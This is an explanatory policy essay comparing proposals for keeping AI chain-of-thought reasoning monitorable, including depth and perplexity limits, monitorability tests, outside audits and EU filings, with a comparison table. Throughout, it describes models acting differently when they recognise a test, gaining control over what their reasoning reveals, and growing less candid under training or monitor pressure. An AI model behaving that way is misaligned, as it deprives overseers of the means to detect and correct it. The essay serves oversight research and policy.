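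In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers and setting shared safety standards. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures as a first step, although they show competitors more clearly where the company stands. A limit on perplexity would restrict models far more than a limit on depth, because it would hold back nearly everything they can do. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objects that the measure is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. If he is right, monitoring could get worse, because OpenAI's study links reinforcement learning, among other factors, to greater control over the chain of thought.

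A more direct approach is to test monitorability itself. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends standard tests of how clear, coherent and faithful a model's reasoning is, with the results included in the document that accompanies each release. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers report whether the chain of thought reads naturally, whether it is faithful, how much misbehaviour monitors detect, and how much the chain of thought helps them detect it. It also asks developers to let outsiders read chains of thought. It found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported all four measures.

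Good tests take time and computing power, and a company runs them only after it has paid for the training and has a strong reason to release the model. The results can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

Outside audits would reduce the need to trust a company's own account. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki calls for widely mandated "safety bars" that a model must meet before development continues, and for independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce them. The policy writer Dean Ball drew a similar lesson from the row over Astra, which he compared to arguing about a public company's finances on social media instead of reading its audited accounts.

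Some outside review has already taken place. When OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of some earlier models during training, it investigated and found no clear harm to monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. But auditors need time and deep access to the model. The UK AI Security Institute couldn't complete its tests of how well monitors could follow Astra when it worked as an agent.

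Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, asked developers in 2025 to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), developers already file such reports with the AI Office, the EU's AI regulator, under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. For a company that already runs the tests, the extra work should be mostly paperwork. But a filing that only the regulator reads wouldn't settle a public argument like the one over Astra, and reporting a fall in monitorability doesn't prevent the fall.

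The proposals differ most in which changes they would detect. The table compares three ways that a model could become harder to monitor.

| Proposal | Better pretraining, same architecture | Many more loops | Training makes reasoning less candid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish or limit depth | Misses it | Detects it before training | Misses it |
| Limit perplexity | Detects it | Only if loops improve prediction | Misses it |
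| Test monitorability | Detects it after training | Detects it if monitors do worse | Detects it if the tests are varied enough |
| Outside audit | Depends on the tests | Detects it with access to the design | Depends on the tests and training records |
| EU filing | Reports what the tests find | Reports what the tests find | Reports what the tests find |

A model whose architecture stays the same would therefore meet a depth limit however much better it got at reasoning without writing. If OpenAI is right about Astra, this is the more important case, and a depth limit would have done little to prevent the fall. A depth limit would still be useful because it would stop companies from making a growing problem worse by adding long hidden computation.

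A model that fails a monitorability test may be repairable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes extra training that encourages a model to keep as much information as possible in its chain of thought about what it will go on to produce. The researchers tried this on models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less informative, for example by compressing it or by training the model against a monitor, and it restored much of what monitors had lost. It also made the behaviour of unaltered models easier to predict on three safety benchmarks. However, a model damaged on purpose may be easier to repair than one that no longer needs to write out its reasoning. The method also trains the reasoning itself, which developers have tried to avoid, so they would need to check that it doesn't teach the model to control what monitors see.
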